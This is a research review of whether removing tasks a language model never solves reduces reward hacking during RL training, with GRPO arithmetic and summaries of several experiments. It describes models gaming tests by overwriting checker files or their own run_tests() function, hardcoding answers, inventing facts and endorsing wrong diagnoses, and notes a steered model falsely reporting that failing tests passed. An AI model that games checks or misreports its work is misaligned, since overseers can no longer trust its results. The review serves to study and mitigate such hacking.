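# Dropping tasks a model never solves: effect on reward hacking and cost to learning

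## What is a zero-pass-rate task, and why would anyone drop it?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each task several times, the program scores every attempt, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use the method mostly for mathematics, where the program compares a final answer with a reference, and for coding, where it runs tests.

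A zero-pass-rate task is one that a model failed on every sampled attempt. Training sets contain many such tasks, and developers often drop them because the algorithm learns nothing from a task that never gives a reward. A newer reason to drop them is that a model that cannot solve a task can earn the reward only by reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task.

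### One coding task, from prompt to update

SWE-Gym is a public collection of 2,438 software tasks taken from GitHub. Each task pairs a snapshot of a code repository with an issue (a written report of a bug or a missing feature) and with the tests from the change that resolved it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, trained a model with 9 billion parameters on tasks from this collection. One task went through the loop like this:

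1. The model receives the issue and the repository as its prompt. The tests stay hidden.
2. It makes eight separate attempts at a fix. One complete attempt is a rollout, and the eight rollouts on the same task form a group.
3. A program applies each patch and runs the tests. The reward is 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise.
4. The algorithm compares the rewards within the group and adjusts the model's weights accordingly.

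Each training step covered 16 tasks, hence 128 rollouts, and a run lasted 80 steps.

The rule behind step 4 is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout against the other rollouts on the same task. That relative score is the rollout's advantage:

advantage of rollout i = (reward of rollout i − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the change is larger when the advantage is further from zero. If two of the eight patches pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing patch gets an advantage of roughly +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If only one patch passes, it gets +2.65 and the seven failures get −0.38 each.

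Now suppose that all eight fail. Every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and the top of the fraction is 0 for every rollout. The standard deviation is 0 too, so strictly speaking the advantage is undefined, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out. Training code usually adds a small constant to the denominator, and the result comes out as zero. The same happens when all eight pass. A group with identical rewards is a unanimous group, and it gives GRPO no reward signal at all. (The standard GRPO objective also contains a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. That term still acts on a unanimous group, but it carries no information about which attempts were any good.)

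A whole run can get stuck this way. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, devotes a chapter to runs that start with a reward of zero, and lists the variance within groups among the first things to check. The missing update comes from comparing rollouts with each other, though. A method that scores each rollout against a fixed constant would still produce an update from eight failures.

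### Honest, hacked and measured success

Code can pass a task's tests without solving the problem. This kind of reward hacking is called test gaming, and the flaw that makes it possible is called a loophole. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying reward hacking, the model has to write an arithmetic expression in solution.py that uses given numbers to reach a target. The loophole is that the model can also edit test.py, which contains the checker, so it can rewrite the checking function to always return True instead of doing the arithmetic.

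Three rates keep these cases apart:

- The honest pass rate, p, is the share of rollouts that solve the task as intended.
- The hack rate, h, is the share of rollouts that earn the reward by a hack.
- The measured pass rate is the share of rollouts that the training reward accepts, which is p + h.

The algorithm receives only the measured rate. For the sum to equal that rate, h has to include accidental passes as well as deliberate gaming. In the SWE-Gym audit, Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests and confirmed that 26.1% of them were wrong. One patch to the pandas library passed every original test while ignoring an argument it should have handled, a mistake that requires no intent to cheat. The sum also assumes that the tests accept every correct solution, and some tests don't.

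Hack attempts are a separate quantity. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) trains models on LeetCode programming problems where a response can define its own test function. It sorts the responses that do so into strict hacks (the solution is wrong and the reward comes from the hack), correct solutions with an attempt, and failed attempts. On held-out problems, under one of the training set-ups, 90% to 99% of responses at every level of difficulty contained an attempt. But strict hacks were about 30 percentage points more common on the hardest third of problems than on the easiest, because attempts on hard problems were less often accompanied by a correct solution. A high hack rate on hard tasks can therefore come from a low p, without any greater inclination to cheat.

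Once p and h are separate, "zero pass rate" can mean two things. If the measured rate is zero, the task contributes no gradient under GRPO, and Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) conclude in *SPEED-RL* that removing it leaves the gradient unchanged. If only the honest rate is zero, the task may still occasionally give reward, but only to hacks, and a lone hack in a group of eight gets the +2.65 advantage from the example above. The case for dropping tasks to prevent hacking is about this second kind of task, which a filter can't identify from the measured rate alone.

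### Where the zeros come from

The SPEED-RL paper sampled 50 rollouts on each of 1,000 problems drawn at random from DAPO-17k, a public set of about 17,000 competition-style math problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model, failed every attempt on about 34% of the problems, and the 7B version did so on 25.8%. Whether a task has a zero pass rate therefore depends on the model as well as the task. Since September 2025, the preprint has carried a notice that the authors are investigating an issue and that results may change. These counts don't depend on the paper's claims about faster training, but the notice doesn't exclude them.

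The share can be higher for repository-level coding. The 9B model failed all eight tries on 54% of the tasks in the pool from which the SWE-Gym audit sampled its main training set.

There are three quite different reasons for a zero.

The task may be too hard for the current model. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tests four training methods on a path-finding puzzle that the base model never solves. None ever received a reward, and all ended with a success rate of zero, even though two trained about five times as long as the others. All the methods learned an easier version that the base model already solved about 20% of the time, which rules out a simple bug in the code as the explanation.

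A model may never solve a task because the task or its tests are broken. In the SWE-Gym audit, 74% of the never-solved tasks in the original training set had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks the model sometimes solved. One such test depends on a private method and a private flag that the issue never mentions. When the researchers added one sentence to another task stating the missing requirement, the model solved it in seven of eight attempts instead of none. Models from two AI families judged the tests, and each time they found a test wrong, an alternative fix had been run to support the finding. Their judgments of what counts as a reasonable fix could still be questionable, but the gap persists under labels that human annotators produced for a separate project (61% against 21%). In this collection, at least, a zero pass rate is weak evidence that a task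 is hard.

The sample may also be too small. If a model solves a task one time in twenty, eight rollouts will all fail about two times in three, and 50 rollouts will all fail about one time in thirteen. A false zero is a task that the model can sometimes solve but that shows no success in a finite sample. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes methods that give every prompt the same number of rollouts, because hard prompts are then likely to show no successes and drop out. It gives those prompts more rollouts instead.

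### Three practices called dropping

The best-known practice is dynamic sampling, which comes from *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance Seed, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. At each training step, the algorithm samples more prompts than it needs, discards every group in which all the answers are wrong or all are right, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. A discarded task stays in the pool and may come up again later. *DAPO* gives efficiency and stability as the motive, because as unanimous groups accumulate, fewer prompts in each batch contribute to the update and the gradient gets noisier. When the team added dynamic sampling as the last ingredient, the score on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, rose from 42 to 50. However, the rule also removes all-correct groups, which are the paper's main focus in explaining the method, so the gain is weak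 evidence about the effect of dropping all-wrong groups.

Dynamic sampling makes each update more informative, but the discarded rollouts still use compute. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, trained a 1.5B model for 1,000 steps with each method and needed 905 GPU hours with the DAPO recipe against 528 with plain GRPO. This doesn't contradict DAPO's report of reaching the same performance sooner, because the number of steps was fixed and the DAPO run finished with a better average score (39.8 against 37.9). Some variants try to reduce the compute by detecting useless groups early. SPEED-RL runs four to eight rollouts first and runs the rest only if the results are mixed. Zhao and colleagues train a small separate model to predict the pass rate before any rollouts, which reduced the total to 530 GPU hours.

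One-time removal is more drastic because it takes the task out of the pool before training starts. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, keeps only tasks solved one to three times in four trials, which leaves 2,699 tasks. For its open-weight model Beam, the developer Reflection discarded terminal tasks that a strong model failed to solve within a set number of attempts (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Reflection acknowledges that repeated failure does not prove a task impossible, but defends the rule as practical. Screening with a strong model removes tasks that look impossible for anyone, but keeps tasks that the strong model can solve even if the model in training can't yet.

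Periodic re-screening is a middle option between the two. Developers train the model in stages, and at each stage they run full rollouts of the current model on the training set and keep the tasks that are challenging but solvable. A task the model could not solve early on can return, provided the developers re-screen the full original set and not just the tasks they kept. Zhao and colleagues object that the estimates of task difficulty lag behind the model, because the model changes continuously while the estimates are updated only occasionally.

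Developers adopted these practices to save compute and stabilize the updates, and in Beam's case also to remove defective tasks. Using them against reward hacking is a separate proposal. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the solvability screen checks that a task works, and other filters guard against hacking. Reflection had a judge look for hacks in the successful rollouts. It also gave an adversarial agent a list of known hacks to try on the tasks, and removed every task the agent cheated on.

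Some evidence makes dropping these tasks look reasonable. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants loopholes in three puzzle games and raises the difficulty over five levels, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. For most of the five models and most of the games, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty. But those models had finished training, so the result shows how models behave on hard tasks, not what they learn from them. The sample was also small, since each model played each game only ten times per level.

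Dynamic sampling alone can't keep successful hacks out of training, because it drops a group only when every attempt gets the same reward. It keeps a group with seven failures and one successful hack, and only removing the task from the pool takes that hack out of training.

The proposal is to remove every task whose honest pass rate is zero, on the grounds that any reward earned on such a task must come from a hack. The objection is that a task with no passes in a finite sample is often one the model could solve with more tries or more training, so removing these tasks may deprive the model of its most useful lessons while leaving the loopholes in the remaining tasks open.

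## How can a task the model never solves teach it to game tests?

A task that the model always fails should be harmless, because GRPO's reward signal comes from differences in reward between rollouts in a group. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a paper about learning from failed attempts, examines a group of eight rollouts that all failed. Four used up their 8,192 tokens without calling the code interpreter, a fifth stopped after a single failed call, and the other three settled on a program whose logic was wrong. GRPO treats all these failures alike, so the group gives no reward signal, and no rescaling can create one.

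When the model can't solve a task honestly, an attempt that passes by a hack is usually the only one rewarded. GRPO then gives that attempt the largest possible advantage.

### One success among sixteen

Suppose that k of the G rollouts in a group pass. The mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. Putting both into the formula for the advantage leaves:

- advantage of each success = √((G − k)/k)
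- advantage of each failure = −√(k/(G − k))

With a single success, k is 1 and the advantage is √(G − 1). In a group of 16 that comes to √15, or 3.87, while each of the 15 failures gets −0.26. (Some training code, including that of *ThinkPrior* (2026), uses the sample standard deviation, which makes the first figure 3.75.)

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) derives the same formula and warns that a rollout which reaches the right answer by chance gets a disproportionate weight when successes are rare. The paper discusses lucky answers, but the formula applies equally to hacks because it doesn't depend on how the rollout passed. A hack is also worse than a lucky guess, because rewriting the tests works on every attempt, while a guess that worked once will usually fail the next time.

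On a task where eight rollouts pass honestly, one passes by a hack and seven fail, each of the nine successes gets an advantage of √(7/9), or 0.88. That is less than a quarter of the hack's advantage on the unsolvable task, and honest solutions receive eight ninths of the total positive advantage. *ThinkPrior* proves that the squared advantages add up to the same total in every group with mixed results. The lone hack on the unsolvable task accounts for 94% of that total, and the hack among nine successes accounts for about 5%.

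Leaving out the division by the standard deviation reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the method, does this, so its advantage is the reward minus the group's mean. The lone hack then gets 0.94 and the hack among nine successes gets 0.44, which lowers the ratio between them from 4.4 to 2.1. The lone hack still gets all of its group's positive push, and the other hack still gets one ninth of its group's. Comparing each rollout with the average of the others gives the same ratio, because it only multiplies every advantage by G/(G − 1), as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* shows.

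The division does affect how fast rare successes grow. The same paper's simulated training loop models each of 6,000 prompts as a single adjustable success probability. In that simulation, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. GRPO's boost is useful when the rare successes are real solutions, but it reinforces rare hacks in the same way.

### How often a hack turns up

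How much this matters depends on how often the model finds a hack by chance. If it does so once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one hack is 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%. That is negligible for one visit to one task, but with 200 unsolvable tasks, each visited ten times, there are 2,000 groups, about 32 of which contain a hack.

The average push toward hacking is still small at this stage. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that as successes become rare, GRPO's expected signal shrinks at least in proportion to the success rate. In the example, a hack gets an advantage of 3.87 on 1.6% of visits, an average of 0.06 per visit. Unsolvable tasks can therefore stay in a training set for a while with no visible effect.

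But each reinforced hack makes the next one more likely. At a hack rate of 1 in 100, about 15% of groups contain a hack, and at 1 in 10 about 81% do. Once all 16 rollouts in a group are hacks, the rewards are identical again and the update returns to zero. By then the measured pass rate has risen from 0% to 100%, so the task looks solved on a training chart.

Hacks appear sooner in larger groups. With 64 rollouts instead of 16, the chance of at least one hack per visit rises from 1.6% to 6.2%, and a lone hack gets an advantage of 7.94 instead of 3.87. In *SimHack*, a study of when hacking takes over in coding runs, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that more rollouts per prompt can make hacking start earlier. Their reward also includes a small bonus for code that compiles, so a group of failures can still produce a training signal. But before any hack appears, that bonus pushes the model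 only toward code that compiles.

### Honest solutions as competition

Solvable tasks produce just as many hacks if the hack rate is the same. If the model visits each of 200 tasks ten times, and eight of every 16 rollouts pass honestly, about 32 groups will again contain a hack. The solvable and unsolvable tasks differ in what else the model learns from those visits.

| 2,000 groups of 16 rollouts, hack rate 1 in 1,000 | Unsolvable tasks | Tasks solved half the time |
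|---|---|---|
| Groups with a hack | about 32 | about 32 |
| Total advantage given to hacks | about 124 | about 28 |
| Total advantage given to honest solutions | 0 | about 16,000 |

Adding up advantages is crude because it ignores how similar the rollouts are and how much learning on one task transfers to others. The zero in the table doesn't depend on either factor. On unsolvable tasks, GRPO rewards only hacks, and the same updates make the honest attempts sampled alongside them slightly less likely.

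The difference grows over time. If each update multiplies the probability of every kind of passing answer by the same factor, honest solutions to the solvable task start out 500 times as common as hacks and stay that way, so hacks level off at about 0.2% of rollouts as failures disappear. On the unsolvable task, hacks are the only answers that pass, so the hack rate approaches 100%.

Real training can change that ratio. When *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a model with GRPO, the share of its test answers that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%, and hacks rose from 56% to 98% of the answers the checker accepted. This shows that a model can lose honest solutions it already had. It doesn't show that a rare hack would overtake common honest solutions, because hacks already outnumbered honest solutions among accepted answers at the start.

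Other researchers offer the same explanation. Deng and colleagues suggest that hacks face "weaker competition" on difficult prompts because correct rollouts are rarer there. That might be why hacking took over early when they ordered the prompts from easy to hard. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) similarly attributes test rewriting to a model's inability to earn enough reward by solving the problems.

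### Does failing make a model more likely to hack?

The calculations so far assume the same hack rate for every task, which probably understates the rate on unsolvable ones. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found that hack rates mostly rose with difficulty. It counted every use of a planted loophole, so a drop in honest wins alone can't explain the rise. But telling the models they would be replaced if they lost had little effect, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked less under such pressure.

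Two studies of models' internal activations directly examine repeated failure, rather than threats in the prompt. For *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, ran the stories back through the model, and extracted a characteristic pattern of activations for each emotion. It then tracked these patterns, which it calls emotion vectors, while the model worked on coding tasks that no legitimate solution could pass.

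One task was to write a function that sums a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Activation of the "desperate" vector was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, and spiked when the model considered cheating. The model then noticed that all the test inputs shared a mathematical property, and it wrote a shortcut that worked only for inputs with that property. Activation fell when the shortcut passed the tests.

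That sequence could be a coincidence, so Anthropic also changed the model's activations directly. Across a set of similar tasks, adding the "desperate" vector increased reward hacking, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it. The extra hacking sometimes came with composed, methodical reasoning, so a developer who reads only the model's text could miss the change.

The word "desperate" may be inaccurate. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares the findings with what is known about emotion in animals and people, and finds only partial or mixed support for calling these states functional emotions. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tests the claim that the vectors capture concepts and not just vocabulary. It averaged fixed word vectors, which don't model a situation, and reproduced much of the evidence that emotions can be read from text, even where the writer had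 avoided naming the emotion. Both criticisms concern what the vectors represent. They don't change the steering result, which matters more for reward hacking.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for something closer to the sense that a task is going badly. They had three open models write stories about 50 ordinary tasks, such as tuning a piano or merging code. The task went well in some stories and badly in others, and none of the stories involved hacking. They took the average difference in activations between the two kinds of story as a direction, which they call task badness.

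They then gave the models coding tasks from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict each other, so a model can pass them only by cheating. In Qwen3.6-27B, task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations over the ten turns before a hack. It rose by only 0.2% in runs that didn't cheat. After the hack, it fell to nearly the level of runs on solvable tasks, but it stayed high in runs that kept failing honestly. No particular level triggered a hack, though, since 73% of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated.

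Steering gave the clearest result. On one task where Qwen cheated in 97% of runs, subtracting a moderate amount of the task badness direction cut that to 39%. Subtracting the same amount of a desperation direction cut it to 64%, and of a direction for impossible tasks to 80%. Qwen still recognized that the tests contradicted each other, but it kept submitting honest fixes for longer. So in this experiment, cheating depended more on the sense of failing than on the recognition that the task was impossible. Subtracting twice as much task badness ended the cheating altogether, but this was because the model reported in 13 of 20 runs that failing tests had passed.

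The evidence from the other models is less clear. Steering against task badness also reduced hacking in GPT-OSS-20B, from 18.7% to 4.0% at the stronger of two doses, but in that model task badness was just as high in honest failures as in hacks. In Gemma-4-31B, steering cut cheating from 42% to 20% on ImpossibleBench but had no effect on a second benchmark, whose rules left it unclear whether the shortcut was forbidden. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues note that the doses that worked were about ten times the natural rise in task badness before a hack, so natural variation probably explains only part of the hacking.

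Neither study trained a model on impossible tasks. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that such training could strengthen the link between accumulated failure and cheating, because the hack both ends the bad state and earns the reward. This conjecture is reasonable and fits the arithmetic of the lone success. It applies best to agents that see the tests fail many times within one rollout, since a model that writes a single answer and never sees the test results has no repeated failures to react to.

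If the conjecture is right, the two effects multiply. Suppose repeated failure made hacks five times as likely on the 200 unsolvable tasks, raising the rate to 1 in 200 attempts. About 154 of the 2,000 groups would then contain a hack instead of 32, and in most of these the hack would still be the only success.

### What removal should change

Dropping the unsolvable tasks would remove the groups in which a hack never has to compete with an honest solution. For agents, it would also remove many of the rollouts made up of repeated failures. Hacking should therefore start later and happen less often.

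Dropping the tasks a model never solves can't rule out hacking, because the remaining tasks have loopholes too. If 1 in 1,000 rollouts is a hack, visiting each of 1,000 solvable tasks ten times, with 16 rollouts per group, would still produce about 159 groups with a hack. On the easier tasks, many other rollouts in those groups would pass honestly, but a hack can be the only rollout that passes even on a task the model sometimes solves. The next table assumes that one rollout in a group of 16 is a hack and that the other 15 either pass honestly or fail.

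| Honest pass rate of the task | Chance that the hack is the only success | Average advantage of the hack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 3.87 |
| 2% | 74% | 3.53 |
| 10% | 21% | 2.56 |
| 50% | less than 0.01% | 0.97 |

A hack on a task the model solves 2% of the time is almost as risky as a hack on one it never solves. A filter that removes only the tasks the model never solves keeps these rarely solved ones, so its benefit depends on how many of them the training set contains. The benefit also depends on how often the model hacks at the start. If it already hacks in one attempt in ten, the tasks it can solve will produce hacks from the first training step, so removing the others can do little to delay hacking.

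If this argument is right, a model trained without the unsolvable tasks should still hack tests, but it should start later and do so less often than a model trained with them. If hacks appear just as early and as often, lone successes on unsolvable tasks weren't the main source of the hacking.

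## Does making the training set easier reduce reward hacking?

In the closest published experiment, a small model trained on easier coding problems began gaming the tests later, and in four runs out of ten the gaming never became dominant. Both results fit the idea that lone hacks on unsolved problems drive the spread of hacking. But the experiment replaced hard problems with easy ones instead of just dropping the problems the model never solves, so how much it tells us about dropping them depends on which problems were removed and which were added.

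### Three LeetCode sets of equal size

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but it doesn't show the function. If the model's answer defines its own run_tests(), the training program runs that version instead of the real tests. The model can then pass with a function that checks nothing, or only the examples in the problem statement. An answer that passes earns 3 points whether or not it solves the problem, and code that compiles earns another half point.

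Each run lasted 400 steps, with 16 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, so the model met each problem six or seven times. Wong and colleagues ran every condition with ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the problems. They compared three training sets:

| Training set | How they chose its 992 problems | Honest pass rate before training |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Problems the model did not solve in all 16 trial attempts | 20% |
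| Medium | A random draw from a larger pool | 38% |
| Easy | The easiest problems in that pool | 49% |

On the hard set, hacking took over in all ten runs. On the easy set, it took over in six and began about 70 steps later on average. The easy-set runs that hacked also kept more of their ability, scoring about 4% higher than the hard-set runs on a shared set of test problems with the loophole closed. The pattern was the same in runs where a monitor penalized suspected hacks.

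The evidence that an easier training set delays reward hacking is stronger than the evidence that it prevents it. The 70-step difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but a split as uneven as ten against six would occur about 9% of the time even if difficulty had no effect (Fisher's exact test).

The way Wong and colleagues count hacks also makes hacking look less common on the easy set. They class a run as hacking once hacks outnumber correct answers, and they don't count an answer as a hack if it overwrites the tests but also solves the problem. If a model overwrote the tests in every response but solved problems as often as it did before training, 80% of its responses on the hard set would be hacks and 20% would be correct. On the easy set, 51% would be hacks and 49% would be correct, so if training raised the honest pass rate by just two points, the run would no longer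 be classed as hacking. The onset measure uses the same count, which may explain part of the 70-step delay. Hack rates on the shared test problems would give a cleaner comparison, because the model's starting honest pass rate on those problems is the same for both training sets.

An easier set might also just slow all learning, in which case the four clean runs would have hacked eventually. To check this, Wong and colleagues continued all the easy-set runs to 800 steps. Hack rates and test scores barely changed for any seed, which is good evidence against a delay, at least within twice the original training time.

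The benefit did not carry over to every kind of task. In a medical chat environment, the model could earn half the reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and easier questions were one of several changes that each helped to reduce this. In a biography environment, the model inflated its score by inventing facts. Wong and colleagues replaced the 500 hardest of 1,496 biographies with easier ones, which made hacking slightly worse when combined with a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's activations to detect hacks). But biographies are graded on accuracy, detail and quality rather than passed or failed, so the model can nearly always raise its score by honestly improving its response. The argument about hacks being the only success in a group therefore doesn't apply, and the result is little evidence for or against it.

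### What the easy set left out

The filter for the hard LeetCode set removed only problems that the model solved in all 16 attempts. Wong and colleagues mention no lower limit, so problems the model never solved stayed in. They then made the easy set by adding back the always-solved problems and leaving out the hardest ones to make room.

The published averages allow an estimate of how hard those left-out problems were:

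1. An average of 20% over 992 hard problems is equivalent to about 198 problems that the model always solves.
2. The random draw averages 38%, so the whole pool should average about 38% too. That requires roughly 288 always-solved problems in addition to the 992 hard ones, since (198 + 288) ÷ (992 + 288) is 38%.
3. The easy set therefore consists of those 288 problems and the 704 easiest of the hard ones.
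4. Its average of 49% is equivalent to about 486 always-solved problems. Subtracting 288 leaves 198, which is as much success as the entire hard set contained.

So the 288 or so problems that the easy set left out had an average pass rate of about zero.

This is an inference, not something Wong and colleagues report. It assumes that they kept the test problems out of the pool. Rounding in the published figures would also allow an average of up to about 6%. Their appendices conflict about what the holdout set contains. In one, it is every problem the filter removed, which should mean problems the model always solved. In another, it is 704 problems that the model did not always solve. The averages fit the first description closely and are hard to reconcile with the second, because 704 extra problems of mixed difficulty would have raised the easy set's average above 49%.

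If the estimate is right, the experiment is closer to a test of removing unsolved problems than "easier data" suggests, because almost all the problems removed were ones the model couldn't solve. The problems added mostly produce groups in which every attempt gets the same reward at first, so a hack gets no advantage. The 704 problems common to both sets also received the same number of visits in each.

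The replacement problems can still affect training. A problem that the model solved in 16 of 16 trials might have a true pass rate of 98%, in which case about 28% of groups would contain at least one failure. In those groups, GRPO reinforces the honest solutions. Wong and colleagues favor a similar explanation, suggesting that the easier set supplies more correct responses, which limit hacking. The competing explanation is that hacks earned their largest rewards on the unsolved problems, so removing those problems slowed hacking. The easy set both added correct responses and removed the unsolved problems, so comparing it with the hard set can't separate the two effects.

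The medium set could serve as a partial control. By the same arithmetic, it contains about 223 always-solved problems and a random selection of 769 hard ones, so it adds nearly as many easy problems as the easy set does, without singling out the unsolved ones for removal. The medium set should give most of the easy set's protection if the added successes matter more, but clearly less if the unsolved problems do. However, the paper's significance tests compare only the easy and hard sets, and with ten runs per set, only a large difference would settle the question.

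The six easy-set runs that hacked don't show that removing unsolved problems fails, either. The 704 hard problems that remained had an average pass rate of about 28%, which can include many problems the model rarely or never solves. If the hard set originally contained more than 288 unsolved problems, some of them remained after the removal.

### Changing the order instead of the problems

In their *SimHack* experiments, Deng and colleagues tried training on easy problems before hard ones, an order a developer might choose if hard problems encourage hacking. Hacking took over earlier with this order than with many of the others they tested.

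Deng and colleagues' evidence comes from 325 runs, with more than 19 million rollouts, on Qwen3-4B and a smaller 0.6B version. Most of the runs used 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems and the same run_tests() loophole as the difficulty experiment. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts are hacks. They also count a response as a hack if it solves the problem but replaces the tests with a harmful version, such as one that accepts a placeholder answer. A higher honest pass rate therefore doesn't automatically lower their hack count.

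Onset is also noisy in this collection. When Deng and colleagues split ten runs of the same recipe into two groups of five, the groups' median onsets differed by about 24% on average. Comparing one run per condition can therefore easily put the conditions in the wrong order.

Because full runs are expensive, the researchers built a simulator to predict when reward hacking would begin. For each problem, the simulator stores the probabilities that a rollout is correct, a hack, or something else. At every step, it draws simulated rollouts for the problems in the batch, then adjusts the probabilities for all problems by amounts fitted to real runs, so a hack on one problem can make hacks on others more likely. Once fitted to ten runs of the 0.6B model, the simulator predicted the median onset for the 4B model with an average error of 11%.

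Deng and colleagues then used it to choose between curricula. They started with four simple orders: random, easiest first, most hack-prone first and most hack-prone last. They also designed other orders by hand, kept the four that looked best in simulation, and trained the model with each of the eight. Onset came 96.6% later on average with the four selected orders than with the four simple ones. Clean accuracy, the share of rollouts before onset that were correct without any hacking, was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

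The 96.6% may overstate the gain over ordinary practice, because the average for the simple orders includes the easy-first order and one that puts hack-prone problems first. A comparison with random order alone could give a smaller figure. Still, all eight curricula used the same problems, so a large delay is possible without removing any.

The easy set and the easy-first order change the batches differently, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The easy set removes the hardest problems and mixes the remaining hard ones with easier ones throughout training. The easy-first order keeps all the hard problems and groups them close together. This is consistent with the explanation that hacks face weaker competition in those batches, although Deng and colleagues did not isolate this cause. If the explanation is right, postponing the unsolved problems could be worse than mixing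 them in, even though dropping them might help.

Their simulator also ranks problems by how much reinforcing a hack on each one increases hacking on the others. They illustrate the ranking with a second loophole, where the prompt shows a few example tests and an answer that passes only those examples still earns full reward. The top-ranked problem is to count the ways to color a grid, and the hack returned fixed answers for three grid sizes and 0 for all others. Another high-ranking hack returned the input number, except when the input was 1.

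Such blatant shortcuts were rarer than ordinary wrong code that happened to pass the examples, yet they eventually took over. This matters for dropping tasks because a low honest pass rate doesn't show how far a hack will spread. A hack that relies on one problem's quirks may do little damage even if it is the only way to pass, while a general trick can spread from a problem the model also solves honestly. If a few problems start most of the spreading, filtering by honest pass rate could remove hundreds of harmless tasks and still miss those few.

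The *SimHack* collection might contain a closer test of removal. Its description lists "prompt-subset selection" among the settings that varied, and one of those subsets could leave out the unsolved problems, but the paper reports no results for any subset. Deng and colleagues plan to release the data, which includes 1,024 rollouts per problem from before training for the run_tests() loophole. Other researchers could use these rollouts to find nearly every problem that the model solves at least once in 200 tries, then check whether any of the subset runs excluded the rest.

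Simulating the removal of unsolvable problems would take little compute, but the current simulator isn't ideal for it. To avoid undefined values, it replaces a starting probability of zero with a small positive number. A problem that the model could never solve honestly in real training can therefore become solvable in the simulation.

### A hidden reward for one word

The two LeetCode studies change which problems the model sees or when it sees them. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) instead keeps the prompts the same and changes how hard it is to earn the honest reward.

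The company, which runs a service for training models, had Llama 3.2-1B write short texts that had to follow precise rules. One prompt asks for a text about the benefits of exercise in exactly five sentences, all in lowercase, without commas, and with the word "energy" at least twice. The visible reward measures how well the text follows nine such rules. Any text containing an unrelated word such as "silver" also earns a hidden reward, which the prompt never mentions. The training reward is a weighted average of the two. Using "silver" stands in for a hack, and a program can detect it without judging intent.

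Prime Intellect varied how many rules counted and how the program combined them:

| Scoring of the visible task | Visible reward during training | Steps until the hidden reward reached 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The text must follow every rule | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1 from the start | 47 |
| Following any one rule is enough | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all nine rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
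| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The hidden word spread fastest when the model could earn almost no reward from the visible task, and slowest when it could improve that reward gradually. Prime Intellect concludes that tasks of medium difficulty are the least prone to hacking. The explanation is that the two sources of reward compete, as they do in coding tasks. When some texts follow the rules better than others, much of the difference in reward comes from the visible task, but if they all earn the same visible reward, only the hidden word can make one score higher than another.

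The first row is the closest match to a task the model never solves, and it supports removing such tasks. The results for very easy tasks don't transfer as well. In these experiments, the hidden reward is added to the visible one, so a model that already follows all the rules can still gain by adding "silver". On a coding task with pass-or-fail tests, a model that already passes gains nothing by hacking, so always-solved problems can be safe to include in a LeetCode training set even though very easy tasks led to fast hacking here.

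Prime Intellect gives one figure for each version and no repeated runs. Deng and colleagues found enough variation between repeated runs that the difference between 47 and 51 steps is probably noise. The difference between 38 and 77 is large enough to take more seriously, though it comes from a different model and task, where results could vary more or less between runs.

In one variation, Prime Intellect tried to block the hack by adding a rule against using the letter "v", so that every text containing "silver" lost some visible reward, but hacking increased. Many ordinary words contain a "v", so the rule also limited how much reward the model could get without hacking. Once the visible reward stopped rising, the model could only gain more by pursuing the hidden one. A developer who closes a loophole by making a task much harder could also increase hacking if another loophole remains.

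### Can a hack be too rare to matter?

Leaving unsolved tasks in the training set may lead to reward hacking even if the model rarely finds a hack at first, because training can make a rare behavior common. Prime Intellect tested how rarity affects the speed of hacking with a simpler prompt, which asked for a story about an ancient forest and set no rules. Each run gave a hidden reward for a different word. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8% of stories before training and took 11 steps to reach half of them. "Midnight" started at 1.6% and took 18 steps to reach half, while "copper" started at 0.31% and took 45. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and was in 47.7% of stories, and still rising, when the run ended at step 100.

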